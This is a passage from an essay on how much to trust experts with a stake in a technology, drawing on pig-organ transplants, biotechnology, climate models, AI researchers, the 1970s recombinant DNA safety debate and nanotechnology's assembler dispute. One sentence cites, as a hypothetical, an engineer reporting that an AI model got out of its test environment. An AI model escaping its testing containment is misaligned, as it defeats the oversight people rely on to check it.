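According to The Expectations Network, the usual lesson of such histories is that early hype often proves vastly out of proportion to the eventual results. In 2003 xenotransplantation looked like a clear example. But the Roslin researcher had left open the possibility of a "phase two" if the field could find new people and more robust technologies, while doubting that this would happen soon. Gene editing, which lets scientists change an animal's DNA at chosen points, later became such a technology.

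In January 2022 surgeons at the University of Maryland gave David Bennett, who was dying of heart disease, a heart from a pig with ten genetic changes. Bennett lived for two months, and doctors later found a pig virus in the heart, so the old worry about diseases crossing between species remained. In March 2024 surgeons at Massachusetts General Hospital transplanted a gene-edited pig kidney into a living patient, Richard Slayman, who died about two months later. The hospital said it had no indication that the transplant caused his death. Tim Andrews received a pig kidney there in January 2025 and kept it for 271 days before surgeons removed it. That year US regulators cleared two companies, United Therapeutics and eGenesis, to begin formal trials of pig kidneys, and surgeons performed the first transplant in United Therapeutics' trial in the autumn.

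Formal trials therefore began about 29 years after the date the British company once expected. The failure to start trials in 1996 was a good reason to distrust the next date from the same people, but much weaker evidence that pig organs could never work. The kidney surgeon's appeal to nature was a claim about what is possible, and a pig kidney that worked in a person for nearly nine months counts against it. But nine months is far from the routine pig heart transplants that surgeons once talked about, and none of this helped patients who were waiting for an organ in 1996.

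The revival of pig kidney transplants is a single case and doesn't show that failed promises usually come back. A promoter who cites it to defend another overdue technology is choosing a favourable example.

The dispute over biotechnology as a whole also involves the distinction between late and false promises. In *The Myth of the Biotech Revolution* (2004), Paul Nightingale and Paul Martin compared the promised revolution in medicine with indicators of what the industry had produced, and found that output had not kept pace with the growth in research spending. They concluded that biotechnology was spreading slowly and in small steps, as earlier technologies had, and that policies that assumed a revolution needed rethinking.

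One objection is that the comparison was made too early. A new drug commonly takes more than ten years to develop, so the medicines on sale in 2004 came largely from research done when spending was lower. Antibody drugs, a product of biotechnology, have since become some of the best-selling medicines in the world. Another objection is that research can cost more for reasons unrelated to biotechnology, such as larger clinical trials. Both objections weaken the comparison as evidence about whether biotechnology works. They do less to weaken the claim that it spread slowly, since success after several decades is consistent with slow diffusion. A government that had expected quick savings for its health service would still have planned badly.

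### Makers who miss their own faults

The certainty trough is useful for judging experts only if makers know the faults of what they make. Myanna Lahsen challenged this assumption in *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), a study of the computer models that project how greenhouse gases will change the climate. She observed and interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists who worked with them, and found that modellers were sometimes less able than some users to identify their models' faults.

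Lahsen also found it hard to separate makers from users. Several groups contribute to a large climate model, so a scientist who writes the code for clouds may have to trust other people's code for the ocean. That scientist is a maker of one part and a user of the rest. An atmospheric scientist who works with measurements every day may be an outsider to the model but much closer to the real atmosphere. The trough has only one horizontal axis, so it can't show distance from the model and distance from the thing it represents separately.

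In a later experiment in climate research, one of a model's makers behaved more as MacKenzie would expect. *Equipped to deal with uncertainty in climate and impacts predictions* (Wesselink, Challinor and colleagues, 2014) reports how members of a British research project rated the sources of uncertainty in one another's papers and their own. Two co-authors of one paper disagreed about how much the structure of its model mattered. The more experienced one, who had helped to develop the model and knew its flaws, considered the structure an important source of uncertainty. The junior co-author thought it mattered less.

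That is a single disagreement in a study with 11 respondents, and several recently qualified researchers also ranked models as a main source of uncertainty. Training seemed to matter too. The two statisticians never judged that a paper had quantified most of the uncertainty from a given source, while the other respondents gave that answer in 20 to 63 percent of their entries. Together with Lahsen's study, this suggests that working closely with a model gives people a chance to see its faults, but that their training and attachment to the model affect whether they do.

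### What AI specialists said about their own promises

The two-role idea fits much of what AI researchers say about themselves. For *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) interviewed 25 UK-based specialists between 2017 and 2019 and studied documents from the AI booms of the 1960s–70s and the 1980s. The specialists worried that hype could damage their research by leading people to expect or fear more than researchers could deliver. Many also admitted that they often exaggerated slightly to win funding.

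The pressure sometimes came from sponsors, so a scientist's confident promise may repeat what they asked to hear. A robotics researcher, to whom Galanos gives the pseudonym Dalia Virtualia, described a psychologist who wanted to use a small desktop robot with children who have autism. Colleagues warned the psychologist not to promise speech recognition, because the systems of the time did not work on children's voices. But the social scientists reviewing the proposal in an internal competition would not approve it without that promise. These reviewers were more confident in the technology than the people who worked on it. Winsberg (2025) describes a similar pressure in climate research, where funders increasingly require studies of health, farming and fisheries to include projections that climate science cannot reliably provide.

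Other interviewees defended the failed forecasts of AI's founders. One called them motivational statements, meant to make people want to join in, and argued that qualifying them would have spoiled the effect. But a minister or investor can't easily tell a motivational statement from a prediction. Another interviewee attributed the forecasts to excitement rather than dishonesty, and recalled that Marvin Minsky, a founder, once thought the problems of machine vision might take a summer to solve. Researchers discovered how little they understood vision only when they tried to build it.

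Minsky doesn't fit the certainty trough well, because he was as close to the work as anyone and very confident. People who build a technology seem to grow cautious by watching things fail, and in a new field nobody has seen many failures yet. The transplant researchers of the early 1990s may have been in the same position before they ran into the later immune barriers.

Caution can also outlast the problems that justified it. An interviewee who had worked in AI in the 1980s suspected that some deep-learning researchers would "get caught out again" once politicians compared results with promises. The interviewee also expected complaints about bias in deep-learning systems, and those did follow. But deep learning, which trains networks of many layers on large amounts of data, also led to the models that now complete a day's worth of software work. Anyone who took the interviewee's remark as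 a forecast that the technology would stall would have been badly wrong. Galanos warns against taking the trough at face value, because not everyone who works in AI is producing new knowledge.

### Heads of AI laboratories

Galanos did not interview the head of any leading AI company and finished the interviews years before ChatGPT, so applying the two-role idea to these executives extends the findings. The idea fits some of them better than others. Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis were researchers before they ran large companies, while Sam Altman came from investing and has mostly used other people's research. Even a former researcher who now spends the week with investors and ministers learns about the newest model largely from staff. As with climate models, different teams gather the data, train the model and test it, so nobody makes all of a large AI model.

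A warning can reflect a user's certainty just as a promise can. Amodei's forecast of a swarm of agents depends on those agents becoming very capable, and Anthropic's investors hope for the same capability in a more useful form. So his alarm doesn't show that he was speaking as a cautious researcher. His wording is some evidence that he was, since he wrote that this *could* happen and gave a range of dates. Comparing the essay with what he told his researchers and investors in the same weeks would provide better evidence.

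People who work closely on something deserve the most extra trust when they report its faults to colleagues who can check. An engineer who says that a model got out of its test environment, and shows the logs, knows things that an outsider can't. The same engineer's reassurance deserves less trust, because makers can overlook faults, as Lahsen's modellers show, and someone who found no problem may not have looked in the right place. Biologists faced this difficulty in the 1970s when they judged the safety of their own work on recombinant DNA.

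Working closely with a technology is a much weaker reason to trust someone's forecasts of dates and social effects. Knowing why a pig kidney fails in a monkey did not enable anyone to predict when hospitals would offer one, because that also depended on regulators, money and a tool that nobody had yet invented. Similarly, an AI researcher may know exactly how a model was trained but have little special knowledge of how employers, armies or governments will use it. Some surveys ask researchers about their reading of the arguments about AI risk, which is a different kind of familiarity from having worked on the models.

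## How scientists with a stake agreed that recombinant DNA was safe

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genes from different organisms, such as a toad and a bacterium. They usually put it into bacteria, which copy it every time they divide.

In the 1970s the biologists who used recombinant DNA warned that it might be dangerous and helped write rules for it. Most of them later decided that they had overestimated the danger, and many argued for relaxing the rules. Few people outside their field knew enough to check their judgment.

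### From the first warning to the end of most controls

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into the bacterium E. coli. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at the Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned to object that E. coli lives in the human gut. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed that part of the experiment, as Donald Fredrickson recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Fredrickson became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of this research, in July 1975 and was responsible for its rules.

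In June 1973, Herbert Boyer described an enzyme to the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, an informal research meeting in New Hampshire. The enzyme leaves cut DNA with "sticky" ends, so that pieces from different species join easily. Two researchers asked for a discussion of the dangers, and on the last morning those still present voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into them.

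The Academy turned to Berg, and in July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment until somebody had assessed the hazards. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or make harmless strains produce toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside cells.

This voluntary moratorium lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Only four or five voted against the final statement, which let most work resume with safeguards. These were both physical, such as sealed laboratories, and biological, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

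The NIH turned these principles into guidelines on 23 June 1976. The same day, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated a total ban that would have covered Harvard and MIT, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015). Other federal agencies adopted the guidelines for research they paid for, but no law required private companies to follow them.

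Between August 1976 and January 1978, specialists held three meetings on the risks, in Bethesda and Falmouth in the United States and at Ascot in England. The NIH relaxed its rules in January 1979 and exempted many experiments. By about 1982 local institutions handled what little oversight remained.

### Susan Wright's explanation

In *Molecular Politics* (1994), Susan Wright, a historian of science at the University of Michigan, used archives, government records and interviews to compare how the United States and Britain dealt with recombinant DNA. She argues in a related essay, *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, that the dispute ended "not through the resolution of technical problems" but through pressure from governments, companies, scientists and parts of the public.

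Her argument starts with the invitations. Berg chose the final list for Asilomar, and everyone on it belonged to what Fredrickson calls molecular biology's elite. Science for the People, a group of radical scientists and activists, complained in *Gene Implantation* that the organisers had invited almost only research directors. On the third day participants received an open letter from the group asking for public involvement but did not formally discuss it.

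Most members of the NIH panel that wrote the guidelines also used the technique or planned to, according to *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977). Time's *Doomsday* reported that critics objected especially to David Hogness, who led the drafting subcommittee while putting fruit fly genes into bacteria in his laboratory.

The people invited also decided which questions to discuss. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025) points out that the Asilomar conference discussed the conditions under which research should go ahead, not whether it should. The organisers excluded biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people. That left a technical problem that biologists could reasonably expect to solve themselves.

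The question then narrowed further. An Asilomar working group had listed three ways animal and plant genes might cause harm once in bacteria: the gene might make a toxic product, it might make the bacterium more virulent or let it live in new places, or the foreign DNA might get into a plant or animal and alter its cells.

In August 1976 specialists in gut bacteria met at Bethesda and focused mainly on whether anyone could accidentally turn E. coli K12, a weakened laboratory strain, into a germ that spreads from person to person. In the transcript, which Wright quotes, one participant said that the public feared epidemics and called the decision to focus on them "molecular politics, not molecular biology". A bacterium can poison the technician who swallows it without infecting anyone else, so ruling out an epidemic would leave much of the original list unanswered.

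The narrow answer then became a general one. After the Falmouth workshop in June 1977, its chair, Sherwood Gorbach, wrote to Fredrickson that the participants unanimously agreed that inserting DNA could not turn K12 into an epidemic pathogen. Ten days later, The New York Times ran a piece headlined "No Sci-Fi Nightmare after All". Some participants protested that Gorbach's summary left out a disagreement about whether K12 could pass its new genes to hardier bacteria.

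Wright's last step concerns what else was happening in those years.

| Year | Decisions about safety | Legislation and business |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Moratorium letter | Stanford applies for a patent on the technique |
| 1976 | NIH guidelines; Bethesda meeting | Boyer co-founds Genentech to sell products made with it |
| 1977 | Falmouth workshop | Members of Congress introduce bills to regulate the research; scientists working with Genentech make a human hormone in bacteria |
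| 1978 | Ascot workshop | The bills fail |
| 1979 | Relaxed guidelines take effect | Investors start to pour money into gene-splicing companies |
| 1980–82 | NIH lifts most remaining controls | Genentech sells shares to the public; US regulators approve insulin made in bacteria |

Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* counts 12 bills that Congress considered in 1977 and 1978. In February 1977 the NIH invited leading scientists to read parts of the proposed laws, including the heavy penalties, and many of those scientists soon lobbied against the bills. That October, one signer of the 1974 moratorium letter wrote another letter, saying both that the danger now looked much smaller and that a House bill was unwarranted.

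Some of the best support for Wright comes from John Tooze, a scientist who ran the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO) and thought the rules were foolish. He told EMBO's historian that the Americans came to Ascot anxious to use the meeting "as a way of dismantling where they'd got themselves", and he thought they were right to do so.

Wright had a stake of her own. Park and Thacher report that she raised the issue at the University of Michigan in 1976, when its trustees planned to invest in a recombinant DNA laboratory. Her history therefore deserves the same scrutiny as Fredrickson's. Her strongest evidence is in documents that others can read, such as the Bethesda transcript and Gorbach's letter. These show that scientists had a motive to reach a reassuring answer and that some of them discussed how the public would react to it, but not that specialists in infection would have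 answered differently without the bills in Congress and Boyer's company.

### What the participants say in reply

In a history written in 1979, Fredrickson concedes that the group that wrote the guidelines lacked experts on infection, but the lesson he draws is nearly the opposite of Wright's. In his view, those experts knew how unlikely K12 was to start an epidemic. The early alarm came from a badly chosen group, and the estimate of the risk fell when better-qualified people joined.

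An exchange at Asilomar supports him. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of gut infections, asked the members of one of the panels proposing strict rules to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that can cause epidemics. They sheepishly admitted that they probably all had too little experience.

The participants also had new evidence. To cause disease, a gut bacterium has to survive stomach acid, attach to the gut wall, compete with the bacteria already there and then harm its host. These abilities depend on many genes, and a random piece of foreign DNA is very unlikely to supply them all. Researchers reported at Falmouth that K12 did not become virulent even when they gave it genes from Shigella, the bacterium that causes dysentery.

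In the same year, biologists discovered that animal genes contain long interruptions. Animal cells cut these out before making a protein, but bacteria do not. Most animal genes copied straight into E. coli would therefore produce nothing useful or harmful, which nobody at Asilomar could have known.

People had worried more about viruses than about bacteria. Tooze and his colleagues argued that a virus particle has evolved to infect cells, while the same DNA inside K12 bacteria lacks the means to enter them. On that reasoning, putting a dangerous virus's genes into bacteria was the cautious way to study it. British and American teams tested this with polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice. They gave mice bacteria carrying polyoma DNA and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus. Some critics found the results less reassuring, because certain forms of the recombinant DNA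 did infect mice when injected.

Signers of the 1974 letter also noted that, by their count, researchers had completed more than 250 investigations without any sign of harm. That was weak evidence by itself. If each investigation had a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster, there would still be about a 78 percent chance of completing 250 without one. The case for safety in 1977 therefore had to rest mainly on the biological arguments.

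The later record is much stronger evidence of safety, because scientists did far more experiments under looser rules. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* states that three decades of research did not accidentally produce any new epidemic pathogens.

Defenders add that the early caution delayed the research only briefly. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the NIH's advisory committee, estimated the delay at two or three years at most in his foreword to Fredrickson's 2001 memoir. In *Self-Regulation of Science*, Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016) cite the episode as evidence that scientists can regulate themselves.

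### Whether the answer was right and whether the process was sound

Fredrickson wrote in 1991 that nobody should judge Asilomar by the fact that no harms appeared afterwards. The same applies to Falmouth, because whether a committee was right doesn't prove whether its method was sound.

The conclusion about K12 was right, as far as anyone can tell after almost 50 years, but it doesn't follow that recombinant DNA in general was safe. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile added a mouse gene to mousepox virus and found that the new virus killed even many vaccinated mice. The finding about K12, a feeble gut bacterium, doesn't cover experiments like this one, which modified a virus that was already dangerous.

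The process had strengths. The NIH held public hearings, published thousands of pages of documents, and paid for experiments that could have gone against its own scientists. But the agency was also the main funder of the research it regulated, which the biochemist Erwin Chargaff called an irreconcilable conflict of interest. The worst failure was in reporting, because anyone who read only Gorbach's letter or the newspaper headline would have thought the experts had settled more than they had.

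Britain provides a rough comparison. Its advisory group included trade unionists who represented laboratory workers, and British policy differed from American policy from 1976 to 1978 before the two became similar again. Wright attributes the convergence to commercial competition and pressure to deregulate, but governments looking at the same new evidence would also have moved in the same direction. The comparison suggests that an advisory group's membership affects how soon people agree, but it can't show which explanation of their agreement is correct.

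### The first alarm came from interested scientists too

Self-interest alone does not explain what these biologists said, because it does not explain the moratorium. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) notes that Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had invented the technique together, both signed the 1974 letter. The signers were asking their own field to stop some of its most promising experiments at a time when being first could make a career. A warning that goes against the speaker's interests is better evidence than one that brings in grants.

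The warning may still have benefited the biologists, who could hope to write the rules themselves if they acted first. When a lawyer at Asilomar suggested that even the secretary of labor might have the final say over those rules, the scientists, by Fredrickson's account, resolved to unite and show that they could finish what they had begun. A determined critic can therefore find a selfish motive for both the alarm in 1974 and the reassurance in 1977, so finding one doesn't help in deciding which was right.

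It is more useful to ask what changed a person's mind. James Watson, a discoverer of DNA's structure, signed the moratorium letter in July 1974 and called for an end to the moratorium at Asilomar seven months later. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, immediately asked what had changed. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, at first wanted tighter limits than Berg's group did and stopped some of his own experiments. He then worked for years on disabled strains of E. coli and came to think that experiments with the K12 strain were harmless, according to the National Library of Medicine. Curtiss's reversal is better evidence than Watson's because it followed work that could have shown the experiments were dangerous.

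### A disputed consensus on genetically modified food

People argued over what the experts' agreement on recombinant DNA meant, and with genetically modified (GM) food they also argued over whether experts agreed at all. Sheldon Krimsky, a science policy scholar at Tufts University who had sat on a citizens' board that reviewed the Cambridge laboratories, challenged the claim that experts agreed in *An Illusory Consensus Behind GMO Health Assessment* (2015). He found 26 animal feeding studies that reported harmful effects or left safety uncertain, and eight literature reviews that reached mixed conclusions.

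The next year, a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published a large review. It found no substantiated evidence that GM crops on the market were riskier to eat than conventional ones, though it acknowledged that many animal studies were small or badly designed. The committee also compared long-term disease trends in North America, where people eat a lot of GM food, with those in western Europe, where they eat little, and found no pattern suggesting harm.

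In 2017, Krimsky and Tim Schwab reported that six of the committee's 20 members had financial conflicts of interest, such as patents or research money from companies, that the review did not disclose. The Academies replied that all the members had complied with its conflict-of-interest policy and that the critics were using their own definition.

Krimsky's count of 26 studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because a feeding study may compare dozens of measurements, such as organ weights and blood chemistry. With 20 independent measurements and the usual 5 percent threshold, a harmless food has a 64 percent chance of producing at least one "significant" difference. In 2016, the biologists Alexander Panchin and Alexander Tuzhikov reanalysed several widely cited studies and found that the evidence of harm disappeared once they corrected for the number of comparisons.

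The finding about conflicts of interest is sounder, but it concerns the committee, not the food. It is a good reason to check the committee's reasoning, and people with no patents can repeat the comparison of disease trends. Krimsky was also right that "scientists agree" is a factual claim that needs its own evidence. Scientists can agree that the GM crops now on sale are as safe as other crops and still disagree about how to test the next ones, and the Academies' review warned against sweeping statements about GM crops.

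### What a policymaker could have checked in 1977

A member of Congress who didn't understand molecular biology could start judging how far to trust the Falmouth consensus by looking at the list of participants at Asilomar. It included four lawyers, as well as scientists from companies such as Merck and General Electric, but no trade unionists to speak for the technicians whom an accident would probably harm first. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, thought ecologists were missing too.

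Cambridge had already set up a citizens' board of residents with no personal or professional interest in the research, including a nurse, an engineer and a homemaker. The chair gave up his vote because he saw a possible conflict with another city post he held. After more than four months and 75 hours of testimony, the board let the research go ahead under stricter conditions than the NIH required. The members had to learn the science from people who were for or against the research, so their judgment wasn't fully independent. But their decision suggests that people with nothing to gain could also find the risk acceptable.

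Congress could also have compared Gorbach's letter with the three hazards on the Asilomar list. The letter dealt with one strain and one outcome, and covered only part of the second hazard.

The dissenting papers were easy to find, but the vote on the Asilomar statement was a poor guide to them. Two of the few who voted against it, Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, had objected to strict rules. The most persistent advocate of caution was Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist who wrote a one-person minority report asking colleagues to wait for safer carriers before joining DNA from animal viruses. Lewis worked with hybrid viruses himself and had hesitated to send samples to laboratories that wouldn't promise to take precautions.

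Finally, somebody could have asked for a list of what remained untested. Such a list would still have been useful in December 1979, when a member of the NIH's advisory committee objected to a plan to exempt most K12 experiments. He wrote to Fredrickson that disabled bacteria had survived in people at higher levels than predicted. Nobody had studied whether they could pass genes to the oxygen-avoiding bacteria that make up most of the gut's population.

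The absence of epidemics also could not rule out illnesses, such as cancer, that take decades to appear. The Cambridge board had recommended a national registry of laboratory workers so that researchers could look for such illnesses. Congress could have paid for that registry whether or not it believed the scientists at Falmouth.

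## How nanotechnology shed its most alarming future

Nanotechnology is the making and use of structures measured in nanometres, or billionths of a metre. People predicted a frightening future for it before it had many products, whereas biologists were already using recombinant DNA when they argued about its dangers. Nanotechnology's most ambitious promise and its worst danger came from the same book. The scientists who later won public funding for the field kept much of the promise but distanced themselves from the danger.

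### The molecular assembler

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then affiliated with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a *molecular assembler*, a device far smaller than a cell. It would hold reactive molecules and bring them together at chosen points, so that each reaction added atoms where the design required. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, does something similar when it joins amino acids in the order that the cell's genes specify.

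An assembler that could build almost anything could also build another assembler. Self-copying would make its products cheap, because one machine could become billions without anybody paying for a factory, but it would also make the machines dangerous. Drexler imagined an assembler that copies itself every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours and 36 doublings, there would be about 69 billion. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if they did not run out of material first. In the "grey goo" scenario, such machines escape and turn the living world into copies of themselves.

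The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that anything could keep doubling. Bacteria that divide every 20 minutes would also outweigh the Earth in about two days if they didn't run out of food. For grey goo to happen, a machine would have to copy itself outdoors, from ordinary matter, faster than living things could stop it. Cheap, precise manufacturing doesn't require such a machine, so a scientist could consistently accept Drexler's promise and reject the danger. Most of his critics instead rejected the assembler itself.

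Drexler thought the technology was inevitable and wanted society to prepare for it. In 1986 he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit, to promote the idea and warn about its risks. But Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay in Wired in April 2000, he feared that nanotechnology, genetic engineering and robotics could wipe out humanity because their products might copy themselves.

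### How the word attracted public money

Granqvist and Laurila (2011), in *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, studied American nanotechnology from 1986 to 2005 using 16 interviews, 12 congressional hearings, Foresight's newsletters and hundreds of news items. In the late 1980s, the few scientists who had heard of nanotechnology considered it science fiction, but some of them found the word useful. In 1987 Britain's National Physical Laboratory offered funding for nanotechnology, which it defined as work in the range of 0.1 to 100 nanometres, so even a chemist who thought assemblers absurd could qualify.

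Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, became the best-known advocate of this wider field. He had first become interested in it through Drexler's book, and he spoke at Foresight conferences in 1995 and 1997. In 1996 he shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms.

A lobbyist told Granqvist and Laurila that officials were receptive because nanotechnology gave politicians a reason to be excited about the physical sciences. The budget for medical research was on course to double over five years, while support for physics, chemistry and engineering stagnated. In January 2000 President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), a research programme that would spend billions of dollars. Clinton asked what would happen if people could arrange atoms one by one, a question the physicist Richard Feynman had raised in 1959 and Drexler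 had popularised. The NNI's founding report, quoted in *The Power of Analogies for Imagining and Governing Emerging Technologies*, predicted effects at least as significant as those of microelectronics, medical imaging, computer-aided engineering and artificial polymers combined.

This was a promise-requirement cycle that relied partly on a borrowed promise. In *Expectations and the Emergence of Nanotechnology* (2007), Cynthia Selin explains that scientists needed one because a definition based on size inspired little excitement, while speculative claims made the field exciting and gave it legitimacy. Later, people shifted the term's meaning toward nearer-term work so that the field could begin to deliver. In *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?* (2011), Jones argues that nanotechnology was never really a new scientific field and calls it a socio-political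 project.

The NNI's definition supports both of them. It covers the understanding and control of matter at scales of about 1 to 100 nanometres, which includes much of existing chemistry, physics and materials science. A physicist told Granqvist and Laurila that it was nice to have a term so broad that "failure is not an option".

### When the fear became expensive

Joy's essay appeared three months after Clinton's announcement. Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey*, which had a first printing of more than 1.5 million copies, described a swarm of tiny machines escaping from a laboratory. Early in 2003 the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation, published a report that drew on the same fears, and Prince Charles and others then expressed concern. Scientists had recently watched Europeans reject genetically modified food, and they worried that nanotechnology would be next. Steven Block,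 a biophysicist at Stanford, told Science magazine that researchers needed to divorce themselves from the "lunatic fringe".

Drexler (2004) blames this reaction on money. He says the leaders of a "funding coalition" feared that public concern would threaten research budgets, so they tried to exclude from nanotechnology the vision that had made it famous. This explanation suits Drexler because it leaves aside the possibility that chemists simply thought he was wrong. The timing is mixed evidence for his account. Scientists were already calling his ideas science fiction in the 1980s, before they had a nanotechnology programme to protect, but they mostly ignored him then. They began attacking him in public after the money arrived and his warnings became widely known.

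They may have overestimated the threat. In a 2006 article, Arie Rip, who had studied membrane technology with van Lente, described the "folk theories" of nanotechnologists, which are beliefs based on some experience but never checked systematically. One was that public reaction to a new technology moves from "wow" to "yuck". The chemist Vicki Colvin told Congress in 2003 that genetically modified organisms had followed this path. According to *Nanophobia-phobia?* (2006), a summary of the article, Rip argued that genetic engineering had faced criticism from the beginning.

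Rip called the scientists' fear of public fear "nanophobia-phobia". In a 1982 study, he had found that the public viewed chemistry much less negatively than chemists expected. He also noted that more readers of *Prey* finished it with a better opinion of nanotechnology. The physicist Richard Jones adds, in *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists*, that insiders widely feared a backlash from a film of the novel, but the film never appeared.

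Surveys from the time support Rip. In a telephone poll of about 1,500 Americans, published by Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie in 2004, 40 percent expected more benefits than risks from nanotechnology, and 22 percent expected more risks than benefits. Most had heard little or nothing about it. *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004) likewise notes that threats had so far played only a minor role in expectations about the field. But an uninformed public can change its mind, and a few alarmed people can be enough to influence politicians.

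### What Drexler and Smalley argued

In September 2001 Smalley wrote in Scientific American that assemblers were impossible. A chemical reaction involves several atoms in a space about a nanometre across, and Smalley assumed that an assembler would need a separate "finger" to control each atom. Since the fingers would be made of atoms themselves, they would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off.

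Drexler replied in an open letter, which Chemical & Engineering News published in December 2003 with three further letters between the two men. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the exchange. Drexler wrote that Smalley was attacking a straw man. Drexler's designs positioned whole molecules, whose bonds hold their atoms in place, so like enzymes and ribosomes they needed no fingers for individual atoms.

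Smalley answered that an assembler would then need something like an enzyme, which surrounds the reacting molecules and guides them through the reaction. Enzymes work in water, he argued, and so can't make steel, silicon or most of the other materials of modern technology. If Drexler had in mind an equally precise chemistry that worked without water, Smalley wanted to know what it was.

Drexler answered by describing a factory in which computers would control tiny conveyors and positioning devices. He said these would prevent most unwanted reactions by bringing molecules together in a chosen place and direction. If a reaction gave the wrong product, engineers would choose different conditions or make something else. Drexler cited calculations in *Nanosystems*, his 1992 technical book, and asked for an independent scientific review.

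In his last letter, Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together usually causes some reaction, but not the one the engineer wants. He had seen no convincing argument that more than a "very, very short" list of reactions would work reliably. He also accused Drexler of frightening children. After giving a talk to about 700 pupils near Houston, Smalley had read 30 of the best essays they had written for the occasion. Nearly half assumed that self-replicating machines were possible, and most of those pupils were deeply worried.

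Drexler was right about the fingers, and Smalley in effect moved to a different objection. Smalley overstated the need for water, since chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents with hardly any water. But his point about the short list was strong. Drexler had calculations, but a working assembler would need many reliable reactions that nobody had demonstrated. Smalley's complaint about frightened children had no bearing on whether assemblers could work.

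Later experiments have not settled the dispute. In 2003 Japanese researchers used a microscope tip to pull a single silicon atom from a surface and put one back by mechanical force alone. Their experiment shows that positioning can control at least one reaction, but it is very far from a machine that builds machines. The 2020 chemistry paper *A molecular assembler that produces polymers* credits Drexler with the assembler idea and describes work on molecular machines that drive chemical reactions as practically still at the "proof of concept stage".

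Kaplan and Radin (2011) explain in *Bounding an emerging technology* why such intermediate possibilities got little attention. They call magazines like Chemical & Engineering News "para-scientific media", publications close to scientific journals that also address other audiences. In their account, the magazine recruited Drexler and Smalley as much as they used it, and it reduced many uncertainties to two opposed views. The controversy attracted readers and influenced policy and research agendas.

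### The study that Congress changed

Congress nearly required an independent review of the kind Drexler wanted. According to Rawstern (2003), the House passed a bill that called for a study of molecular manufacturing, including its technical barriers and how long it might take. The final law instead called for a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible. In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves without a machine to place them, as soap molecules do when they form a bubble. Chemists could already do this, so The New Atlantis argued that the new wording made the study useless.

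The New Atlantis, which was sympathetic to Drexler, reported that an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, had admitted asking Senator John McCain's staff to remove the original study. Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* quotes the group's president, Mark Modzelewski, giving a different reason, that scientists and Congress had no interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". Both accounts may be true. But companies confident that the idea was nonsense had little to fear from a study of it, unless they thought the study would make the idea look respectable.

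The US *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) authorised about $3.7 billion over four years for five agencies. It also ordered a separate study of responsible development that was to consider self-replicating machines and their release into nature. Congress kept the question of how to guard against such machines but dropped the explicit question of whether anyone could build the assemblers they would depend on.

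The committee that carried out the feasibility study looked at Drexler's proposal anyway. In its report for the National Research Council, *A Matter of Size* (2006), it concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates or speed of molecular manufacturing systems, and recommended funding researchers who could link their theories to experiments. The committee did not call molecular manufacturing impossible, as Smalley had, but it also did not endorse Drexler's claim that it was feasible.

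### The trillion-dollar forecast

Nobody demanded a feasibility study of the field's best-known economic promise, a market of $1 trillion a year by 2015. The figure came from a 2001 report by the National Science Foundation, a government agency that paid for much of the research. Mihail Roco, who edited the report with William Bainbridge, was also a chief architect of the National Nanotechnology Initiative. The estimate relied on experts at large companies with nanotechnology programmes, so everyone involved had a reason to hope for a high number.

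The largest items were $340 billion for materials, $300 billion for semiconductors, $180 billion for medicines, $100 billion for chemical production and $70 billion for aerospace. These sums covered products that would depend on nanotechnology or be affected by it, but most of the products' value would not come from nanotechnology itself. The medicines figure, for example, was based on the assumption that about half of all drug production would depend on nanotechnology.

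People who repeated the figure often left out this definition, and later forecasts were larger. The market research firm Lux Research predicted $2.6 trillion for 2014. Macnaghten's *Researching Technoscientific Concerns In-the-Making* cites the firm's 2008 projection of more than $4 trillion by 2015.

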